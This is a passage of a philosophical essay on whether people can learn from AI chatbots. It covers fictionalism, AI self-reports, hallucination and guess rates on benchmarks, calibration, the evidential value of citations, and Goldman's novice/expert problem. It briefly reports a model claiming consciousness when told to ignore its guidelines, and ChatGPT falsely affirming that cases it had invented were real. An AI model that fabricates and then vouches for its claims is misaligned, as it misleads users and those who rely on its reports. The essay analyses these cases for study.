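*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) takes the more radical view that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. Most theories hold that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, the conventions the speaker follows, or the right causal connections to things in the world. Mallory argues that the chatbots of the time lacked all three. To explain how people still learn from chatbots, Mallory suggests that users engage in make-believe. Someone who asks Siri when a film starts can imagine that Siri is answering, just as a child playing with a doll imagines that it is a baby without believing it.

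The test case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was like someone who cries at the theatre, and that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

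Make-believe explains how people understand the output, but not why they should believe it. Mallory's example is a pocket calculator, which means nothing by the marks on its screen. We treat the marks as numerals and learn sums from them because they reliably match correct arithmetic. People can play the same game of make-believe with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing from it because its messages don't match the facts. So on this view too, the patient's reason to believe the answer depends on the system's reliability, which Mallory says has to be worked out separately for different systems.

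### Whether the difference matters to a hearer

Fricker asks in the abstract whether the difference in kind between real and fake testimony affects how it can spread information. She had answered this for one simple case in 2015, in a passage Freiman quotes. When a traveller discovers that a station announcement is automated, Fricker wrote, the discovery "does not, in this case, undermine the basis she has" for believing it. That case is easy because a person recorded the words and the railway has good reason to play the right ones. A language model composes its own sentences, so the traveller's case doesn't settle the patient's.

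A patient might consult three sources that are each right 95% of the time: a thermometer that shows whether she has a fever, a language model that answers her questions about drugs, and an honest friend, a nurse, who answers the same kind of questions. If she knows nothing else about the three, she has equally good reason to believe each of them. It would be strange for her to be less sure she has a fever because the thermometer hadn't promised anything. So the difference in kind between the sources does not seem, by itself, to affect how much she should believe them.

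It does affect what evidence the patient can have about reliability. A friend can go wrong by lying or by making a mistake. Suppose that the friend is sincere 99% of the time and right in 96% of sincere statements. Ignoring lies that happen to be true, the friend is right

0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 95%

of the time. The patient can learn about the two factors separately. A friend who has started selling painkillers may be less sincere, and one at the end of a night shift may be less accurate. If a language model has no sincerity to judge, the patient loses these clues. A thermometer has no sincerity either, but the patient knows roughly how it works, and can guess that a reading taken just after a hot drink will be too high. With the model, the patient can't rely on familiar human motives or on a simple mechanism. A 95% score on one set of questions is therefore a less secure guide to the next set than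 it would be for the friend or the thermometer.

A promise can also be evidence, because people tend to be careful when their reputation is at stake. When a friend says "I'm certain, I looked it up", that is a sign that the claim is true. A model can produce the same words without any concern for its reputation. If a company has trained and tested the system so that it writes "certain" only when it is nearly always right, the word is good evidence again because of that testing.

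A defender of the assurance view would say that this treats the friend as a complicated thermometer. When a friend tells you something, you normally believe *the friend*, and don't calculate how often such statements are true. Annette Baier similarly distinguished trust, which others can betray, from reliance, which they can only disappoint. People who get all their answers from machines would miss something that matters in friendship and have nobody to reproach when an answer was wrong. But none of this gives the patient a reason to be less confident that ibuprofen raises lithium levels.

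### AI statements about the system itself

An AI system's reliability varies with the subject, and people treat its statements about its own feelings very differently from the rest. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) observes that users argue with AI answers, accept corrections from them and cite them to others. Using a distinction from Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, Petruzella says that these users treat the system as an *informant* rather than a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. But when a system produces a sentence such as "I find this problem interesting", the same users dismiss it at once as a product of training. Petruzella replies that training also produced the sentence that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Many people are also inconsistent in accepting an AI system's denial that it has feelings while explaining away an affirmation. Petruzella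 argues that people who reason like this could never find out if AI systems had feelings, without arguing that the systems do have them.

Petruzella considers the objection that AI statements about history have a source in evidence that AI self-reports lack. Historians studied evidence about the Battle of Hastings and wrote down what they found, and models learned from their books. The training text contains descriptions of human feelings but no observations of the model's own states. Petruzella answers that we don't ask for a documented path from evidence to statement when a person reports a pain, and that people trust AI statements about history mainly because they can check them. Anyone who rejects all AI self-reports should also say in advance what evidence would change their mind.

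The last demand is fair, but the comparison with pain is less convincing. We have good grounds for thinking that people say they are in pain *because* they are in pain, even if we can't trace every step. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, makes this causal link the central issue. A statement about a system is evidence about that system only if the word "I" refers to the system and the state it reports helped to cause the statement. Likewise, a person's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain only because the rain is one of the reasons they made it.

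Šekrst traced the origin of such statements in small models whose developers had published the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" did not occur in one large collection of ordinary text and occurred 0.28 times per billion fragments in another. It occurred at least 2,398 times per billion in the example dialogues used to train OLMo 2 as an assistant. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the trained assistant denied it in 23 of 25 trials. When instructed to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25 trials, with details such as riverside walks and birdsong.

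These answers seem to follow the prompt and the training examples more than any lasting state of the model. But the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants, so the results don't rule out that a larger system's self-reports have the right cause. Petruzella cites early research that found internal structures correlated with what models report about themselves. Such research could in principle show that some self-reports do have the right cause.

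Šekrst accepts that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. This answers the charge of inconsistency better than a blanket appeal to training does. Blood tests on patients helped cause the sentence "ibuprofen can raise lithium levels", through the articles and labels that a model learned from or retrieved. We know of no similar route from a model's feelings, if it has any, to a sentence about them.

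The patient may also meet more ordinary self-reports, such as "I checked the regulator's label" or "I'm confident about this". Petruzella notes that researchers already take reports of uncertainty seriously, because they can measure whether a system makes more mistakes when it expresses doubt. Someone who can see which pages the system opened can also test its claim to have checked the label. Without such a test, these sentences add little to the answer. When one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given were real, it said they were, but it had made them up.

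### Putting a person back

An institution that receives AI-written work can require a person to answer for it. Suppose the organizers of a mathematics conference worry that AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. They let authors use AI, but they make every submission public under its authors' names, limit each person to five submissions, and require a video of one of each paper's authors explaining the work.

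These rules would come close to what Sparrow and Flenady recommend, since a named person with a professional reputation would vouch for whatever the AI contributed. The video would mainly push an author to understand the work well enough to explain what the theorem means and why it matters, because a proof checker is often a better way to find out whether a proof is correct. An author could still rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and a recording can't answer questions. But colleagues would know whom to ask afterwards, and they would lose some respect for an author who couldn't reply.

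The patient can do something similar by taking the AI answer to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist knows about lithium and confirms the warning, the patient has a competent person's word for it, and someone to complain to if it is wrong. If the pharmacist just reads the answer aloud, the patient still has someone to complain to, but hardly any more reason to believe it.

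## How reliable AI answers are, and whether a user can know it

Except on a pure version of the assurance view, it matters how often current AI systems are wrong and whether the patient could find that out.

### How often models guess, and how often they are wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, describes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company asks each model 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model must answer without web search or other tools. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each reply with the known answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

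The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", though "guess rate" would be a clearer name. Among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, it is the share to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

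A patient who heard that a system "hallucinates 59% of the time" might conclude that most of its answers are false. But the rate leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 40, which makes about 24 wrong answers, and the second guesses on 4% of them, which makes fewer than two. The share of wrong answers among all the answers each model gives is then

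23.6 / (60 + 23.6) ≈ 28% for the first, and 1.6 / (60 + 1.6) ≈ 3% for the second.

In general, if a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and has a guess rate of *g*, the share of its answers that are wrong is

g(1 − a) / (a + g(1 − a))

The same calculation works for real models. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, the percentage of questions a model got right minus the percentage it got wrong, so a reader can work out the rest from two of the published figures. The words in brackets are settings for how much computing the model does before it answers.

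| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

The guess rate for Fable 5.2 and the number right for Opus 5.5 come from rounded scores, so they could be off by a few points. GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because Artificial Analysis' announcement gave only its rank for correct answers, second to Fable 5.2. That rank means it got between 65 and 79 right, and that between 14% and 24% of its answers were wrong.

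Fable 5.2 guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it can answer more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess on. Argon rarely guesses. Hardly any of its answers are wrong, but it gave no full answer to half the questions.

Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is, so a ranking by knowledge alone can lead a user to choose the wrong one. Suppose that the user believes whatever the model says and that each right answer earns one point. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon 53. If the penalty is more than about three points, Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.2. If it is ten, as it might be for someone deciding which drugs to combine, Argon scores 27, Carbon 12 and Fable 5.2 minus 41, so that user would do better not to ask Fable 5.2 at all.

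### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives the best-known explanation of why models state falsehoods. Part of it concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow patterns that a model can learn, but others, like the birthday of a minor public figure, are arbitrary and hard to learn if the training text mentions them only once. Kalai and colleagues derived a rough lower limit on the resulting error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Similarly, a model's answer about the effect of ibuprofen on lithium, which appears in thousands of documents, should be much more reliable than its answer about a rare drug combination that one case report describes.

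This explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it guesses instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Because developers want good scores, they train and select models that guess.

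A penalty changes the incentive. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points and that a model's chance of being right is *p*. Answering is worth p − c(1 − p) points on average, which beats the zero for staying silent only if

p > c / (1 + c)

Kalai and colleagues proposed that test instructions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. Artificial Analysis (2025) has subtracted one point for each wrong answer since the first version of its AA-Omniscience benchmark. With that penalty, a model improves its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. This is stricter than most benchmarks but still far too lax for the patient, who would hardly want an answer about lithium that is barely more likely to be right than wrong. To make a model abstain whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right, the penalty would have to be 19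 points.

Guess rates respond to what developers do, which fits this explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google's models show that a leading developer can get the rate much lower. But the incentive to guess remains, since people who rate answers may also prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance.

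### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

The patient could live with a fairly high error rate if the system marked its own doubtful answers. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. (Magnus used the word differently, for a reader's practice of testing a source on familiar subjects.)

Language models can be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues cite a result OpenAI published in 2023, in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training and much less closely after the later stages. One would expect this if the later training rewards confident answers.

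Evidence about the models people use now is thin. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) says that frontier models tend to be overconfident, but the studies it cites date from 2020 to 2023. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions released in early 2025, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. The leading models of the time got roughly nine in ten questions wrong, and their confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. That is a very poor result, but the exam excluded questions that existing models could answer, and almost any confident model would look overconfident on the rest. Artificial Analysis still asks for a confidence score when it runs a refined version of the exam, but it reports only how many answers are right.

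Guess rates are only indirect evidence of whether a model's wording shows when it is likely to be wrong. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer might still word those guesses more cautiously than its other answers, and the grader would mark them wrong anyway. So it would be rash to conclude either that the 2026 models' expressions of doubt are worthless or that a patient can rely on them.

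Even good calibration may not help much. About 87% of Fable 5.2's answers on AA-Omniscience were right. If it had added "I'm 87% sure" to each, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that test, but its stated confidence would not have helped anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Calibration can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a system says "90% sure" equally often about medicine and history, but is right 82% of the time in medicine and 98% in history. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but a patient who relied on that confidence would trust it too much.

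### Which average applies to one question

The patient's question belongs to many classes at once, from factual questions in general to questions about well-known drug interactions. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference-class problem*. It is a statistical relative of the generality problem for Lackey's reliability condition. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics.

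AA-Omniscience covers a broad range of questions, and the patient's isn't typical of them. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in autumn 2026, it cut the number of questions from 6,000 to 3,000, partly by removing "saturated" ones, which nearly every good model answers correctly. The effect of ibuprofen on lithium is described on the regulator's label, so a question about it would probably have been removed. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas the patient's system could look things up. Both differences suggest that the error rates in the table overstate the chance of a wrong answer to the patient's question, although searching introduces errors of its own.

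Changing the questions can change how models compare. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's guess rate on the older set was 15% and GPT-6 Astra's was 51%. With both models unchanged, Argon's rate fell to 4% on the newer set, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved, at 50%. Argon therefore appeared to guess about a third as often as GPT-6 Astra in the September figures, but less than a tenth as often in the October figures.

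Accuracy also varies by subject. In the first AA-Omniscience results, models from three companies led in the six subject areas, and Artificial Analysis advises people to choose a model for their particular use instead of by its general performance. A new version of a model can also score higher on average while doing worse on one kind of question. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the company's overall index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about computer code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Someone who used it for questions about code and looked only at the overall index would have thought the new version was better.

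Scores for single topics would be more useful to the patient, but they are less precise. If AA-Omniscience divided its questions evenly, each of the 42 topics would have about 71. For a model that gets 60% right, the margin of error from chance alone would be roughly 11 percentage points either way, compared with less than two points for the whole test. Narrowing the class further, to lithium interactions, might leave one question or none. The two aims in Reichenbach's advice therefore conflict, because narrowing the class weakens the statistics.

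Much less is known about how the wording of a question affects reliability. Artificial Analysis puts each AA-Omniscience question to a model once, with the same instructions for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure whether a model would answer differently if the question were badly phrased or asked again. Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that formatting changes that didn't affect meaning, such as spacing and punctuation, shifted one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. Today's leading models are probably much steadier, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test this.

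How often a model guesses depends heavily on its version and also on its effort setting, and a patient who sees only the product's name can't tell which version or setting they are using. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did on the same questions (59% against 50%), so an upgrade isn't always an improvement in this respect. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, which is hardly enough time for a tester to publish results and for a patient to hear about them. Gemini 4 Carbon's guess rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort.

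Older impressions are even less useful. In the winter of 2025–26, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best net score of the leading models, 13. It got 54% of the questions right and guessed wrong on 88% of the rest, so about 43% of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.2 gets 13% of its answers wrong, on a set with many of the easy questions removed. Someone who had good reason to distrust AI answers a year ago may now be too suspicious.

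### What would make reliability knowable

Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that people should be able to verify three things before they trust AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. The system should be competent, its claims should be ones that others can test and refute, and its behaviour should be what would count as intellectually virtuous in a person. In their view, which is close to Lackey's, a system doesn't need to have beliefs or understand what truth is, as long as it reliably behaves in the right way.

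They want agreed competence thresholds for each subject before a system goes into wide use, with experts supervising the tests and trying to make the system fail. The system should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also keep up with changes and their consequences. If there is a new pope, for example, it may also need to revise what it says about the Catholic Church's views. For the patient, a system would have to pass a test on drug interactions, and pass it again when the regulator changed its advice.

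A system that makes refutable claims would explain on request how it reached its conclusion, which tools it used, how it chose its sources and what would show the conclusion to be wrong. Marchal and colleagues compare this explanation to the methods section of a scientific paper. The claim "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" is hard to refute, because a patient whose level stayed the same would not contradict it. A pharmacist could more easily check a specific claim such as "Regular use raises the level by about 0.1 millimoles per litre on average, according to this review."

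A system can write a convincing account of its reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that users faced with a complex explanation either ignore it or trust the system more merely because it gave one. So this requirement helps experts who can follow up the account more than it helps the patient, who would benefit mostly indirectly.

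The virtues include truthfulness, willingness to revise a view, and humility about the limits of one's knowledge. The guess rate is already a rough measure of humility, but it has to be paired with a measure of competence, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a guess rate of zero. One of the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model.

Google sells AI systems, so it has an interest in how people define a trustworthy one. The conflict of interest is greater when a company reports its own results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed the rate to 2% later that afternoon and lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the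 numbers to reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform. That may be true, but readers had no way to check it.

These figures are also very different from Artificial Analysis' 51% and 92% for the same two models. The companies were evidently using one name for different measurements. A patient who saw only "hallucination rate: 2%" might take it for the chance that the answer about ibuprofen was wrong, which neither company's number measures.

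An outside tester has less reason than a model's developer to overstate its performance, but may still depend on the companies it tests. Google was letting only selected users try Gemini 4 Carbon when Artificial Analysis published its results for the model, and the following month Artificial Analysis announced that it had helped Google DeepMind launch a new benchmark. These facts don't suggest that the scores are wrong, but they are a reason to want several testers and methods that others can repeat.

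Testers also have to stop developers from training models on the test questions. For the new version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis dropped the 600 questions it had made public. It published some of the new questions and kept others private. When the new version came out, average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two groups. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public ones.

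The patient most needs a score for the right subject, from a test of the product as people use it, with search switched on and questions in patients' own words. OpenAI's HealthBench comes closer to this than AA-Omniscience does. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and a model grades each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. But it covers everything from emergencies to global health, so even a good score would be weak evidence of how reliably a product answers questions about lithium.

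A narrower test is feasible. Pharmacists could write 300 questions about lithium and other medicines, mixing dangerous cases with safe ones so that a system couldn't pass by warning about everything. If the system's true error rate on such questions were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the rate was below 1%. The result would hold only for the version tested, so the developer would need to repeat the test after each update and show the version beside each answer. A public log of significant changes to a model and of false outputs its developer has retracted, which Marchal and colleagues suggest, would help with this.

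## What a citation can add to a reason for belief

The link beside the sentence about ibuprofen is relevant to that one sentence, unlike a test score. How much it adds to the patient's reason for belief depends on which of three purposes it serves.

A citation can pass on the testimony of the researchers it names. When an AI system cites a study to tell a patient that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, the patient can believe it because researchers who measured those levels reported it, and the AI system only relays their report. A citation can also be a sign that whoever made the claim took care over it, even to a reader who never learns what the cited work says. It also lets someone check the claim against the cited work.

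The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts ordinary testimony with argument, in which a speaker offers reasons. People don't expect a stranger who gives directions to explain how they know the way. Some languages, however, have evidentials, which are forms that indicate what kind of evidence a speaker has. A citation is a little like an evidential because it shows where a claim is supposed to come from without setting out the evidence.

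### Passing on what the authors found

The patient can learn from the cited researchers only if the study exists, because a fabricated study has no authors whose word the system could pass on. The study also has to contain the claim it is cited for, and citations fail this requirement often enough that researchers measure the failure rate.

The cited authors must also be competent, and their findings must still hold. Medical researcher Weikuan Gu's team asked ChatGPT questions based on information from 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, according to a press report reprinted in the AI Incident Database. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The team used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the problem is not limited to that model. The papers were real and the chatbot may have reported them correctly, so only a reader who clicked through would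 have seen the retractions. A source can also go out of date without being retracted. Shaier and colleagues give the example of documents that name Barack Obama as the current US president, which were correct when written.

A harder condition is that nobody picked the study against contrary evidence. Suppose that a drug has no effect on lithium levels, and that 20 teams study it, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. The chance that at least one team finds an effect is

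1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI system can accurately cite a real study by competent people and still mislead readers by leaving out studies that disagree. Systems that write the answer first and then look for a page to support it seem especially prone to this, because they search for agreement. A systematic review is safer to cite because it is supposed to include the studies on both sides.

If the system cites several works, they should also be independent of one another. If three links lead to a hospital leaflet, a news story and a health blog that all paraphrase the regulator's label, the patient has only the regulator's testimony.

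The patient can look up a cited study to check whether it exists and, often, whether its findings match the answer. The patient needs some knowledge of pharmacology to judge the authors or to know what contrary work they should have mentioned.

### A citation as a sign of care

A person who cites a study has usually had to find it, and risks embarrassment if a reader looks it up and finds that it doesn't support the claim. Both make citing harder for someone who is making things up, so a footnote in a textbook is some evidence of care even if you never follow it.

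An AI system can instantly add a link to any sentence without risking embarrassment, so its citations are a sign of accuracy only if it is more likely to cite true claims than false ones. Readers can calculate how much this difference should affect their confidence in a claim using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The lithium example in numbers

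The rule is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has odds of 4 to 1, it has four chances of being true for every chance of being false, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.80. To take account of a new piece of evidence, you multiply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of this evidence if it is false)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If you would be equally likely to see the evidence either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

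The numbers that follow are invented. Before asking the system, the patient thinks it as likely as not that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, so the odds are 1 to 1. The system is four times as likely to assert a claim of this kind when it is true as when it is false. Once it has asserted this one, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

The patient then notices the link. If the system cites something for 90% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 0.80 regardless of the journal's reputation. If it instead cites something for only 60% of its false claims, the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.86.

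Finally, the patient opens the study. Suppose a reader who does this finds support for 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Finding support then has a likelihood ratio of 8, so the odds become 48 to 1 and the probability 0.98. If the patient finds no support, the likelihood ratio is 20% over 90%, or about 0.22, and the probability falls to 0.57.

The same figures are perhaps clearer as a count of 1,000 answers:

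| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| No citation | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Citation, unopened | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Citation opened, support found | 576 | 12 | 98% |
| Citation opened, no support found | 144 | 108 | 57% |

A reader who believes every answer with a link is wrong one time in 7, compared with one time in 49 for a reader who believes only the answers that the linked study turned out to support. So a citation that takes the system no effort to produce adds little until someone opens it. Shaier and colleagues warned in 2023 that people are more likely to trust a statement merely because it has a citation beside it, and are unlikely to examine each citation. Readers who don't check treat answers that are right about 86% of the time as if they were right about 98% of the time.

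In this example, a missing citation is more informative than a present one because it lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50. If a developer made the system cite something for every sentence, readers would have more to check but would lose that clue. A claim can also be true even if its citation fails a check. More than half of the claims in the last row are true, but the system chose a bad source for them.

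Whether the check is worth the patient's time depends on the answer. The patient read a warning, which is easy to follow. They would sensibly avoid ibuprofen whether the probability that the warning is right was 0.98, 0.80 or even 0.57, so nothing they could find in the study would change what they do. If the system had said that ibuprofen was *safe*, a one in 7 chance of being wrong would be far too high, and one in 49 might be too high as well.

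### When other people do the checking

The patient might ask a pharmacist to read the study, which would help at least as much as reading it without one. Usually, people hope that somebody else has already checked. This is reasonable for a textbook, because thousands of readers see the same footnote and one complaint can protect the rest. But an AI system may have written its answer for this patient alone, and then nobody else will see that sentence next to that link.

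Other people can check how reliably the system cites sources. Suppose outside auditors open a sample of its citations and publish the failures, and the developer responds by changing the system so that it cites something for only 15% of its false claims instead of 60%. The likelihood ratio of an unopened citation then rises from 1.5 to 6, and the odds that the claim is true become 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, which gives the patient most of the benefit of opening the study.

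Auditing works only for the faults that auditors look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that gossip columnists would probably lose their jobs if the easily verified parts of their reports were mostly wrong, which leaves them some freedom with the rest. Similarly, if auditors test only whether links open, developers will make sure that they do. The patient also needs some reason to think that audits take place, not just that they could, because if every reader assumes that someone else has checked, perhaps nobody has.

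### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Citations can also conflict. The AI system might cite a study that warns against ibuprofen while a second system cites one that found no problem. The anti-reductionist's default doesn't help the patient, who can't accept both claims.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The question is as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is bound to be blind. Goldman replied that a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He listed five places where a novice could find them:

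- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including the credentials they award;
- evidence of interests and biases;
- track records.

Novices have trouble using experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. Goldman counts speed and smoothness as much weaker signs, since a well-coached witness has them too. With AI systems, even the ability to answer objections is a doubtful sign, since they can produce rebuttals as readily as explanations.

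An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to investigate. Goldman cites a finding that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient who can't follow a paper's statistics may still be able to find out who paid for it. Bias that affects a whole field is much harder to notice, because every expert an outsider consults could share it.

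Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them even when they can't judge an expert's present answers, because a statement that only experts can check at one time may be plain to anyone later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a blood test will settle a prediction that a particular patient's lithium level will rise after a week on ibuprofen. But the patient may never be able to check a general claim about how the kidneys handle lithium.

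Not everyone thinks such evidence is good enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but is also pessimistic about their chances of settling it by judging the experts. A patient who gets two conflicting AI answers about lithium may do best to believe neither and not take ibuprofen until a pharmacist has looked at both answers.

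### When several sources count as one

Goldman's objection to siding with the majority is that agreement may show only that people copied one another. A guru's devoted followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

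He showed this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, X the first expert's belief in it and Y the second's. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The first fraction measures how strongly the first expert's belief supports the claim by itself. The second compares how likely the other expert is to agree when the claim is true and when it is false. A blind follower agrees in either case, so this fraction is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no support. The same holds for someone who is 40% likely to agree with the first expert whether the first expert is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A second opinion adds support only if the other expert is less likely to agree when the first expert is wrong.

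Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study is 80% likely to report a rise in lithium levels if ibuprofen causes one and 10% likely if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, one such study raises the probability that ibuprofen causes a rise to 0.89. A second, equally good study by another team with different patients raises the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the second link instead leads to a leaflet whose author copied the first study, the probability stays at 0.89.

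Experts can be partly independent without working in isolation. Goldman allows that a second expert may start from the first's reasons, look for flaws the first never considered, and agree only after finding none. Suppose a reviewer who does this would endorse the study 90% of the time if its conclusion is true and 45% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the reviewer's endorsement raises the probability that the conclusion is true from 0.89 to 0.94.

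Counting experts can still mislead when each one is slightly independent, because a small group of careful people may outweigh a large group who mostly follow their leaders. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does look doubtful when the hearer is unsure how good the first expert is. If many well-informed doctors choose to follow one pharmacologist on lithium, their choice is evidence that the pharmacologist is reliable, even if none of them has checked the particular claim. A much-cited paper may deserve some extra credit for the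 same reason. But this holds only if those who cited the paper chose it with some care, and an AI system may have cited it merely because it came first in a search.

Independence also matters to the calculation about the patient, because the system may have based its claim on the study it cites. The 10% figure for how often a reader finds support for a false claim is plausible if the system mostly errs by inventing or misreading studies, since opening the link will usually expose those mistakes. But if it mostly errs by accurately repeating bad studies, a reader will often find support for its false claims. If that happened with 60% of them, finding support would raise the probability only from 0.86 to 0.89.

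### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the extreme case of a source that anyone can check. Mathematicians also rely on testimony, because none of them can verify every result personally. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". One remedy is the formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer program normally does the checking, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Translating a proof into Lean used to take years of human labour, but in 2026 AI systems began to do it on a large scale. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

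On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Counting the three as separate successes would have been the mistake Goldman warned about.

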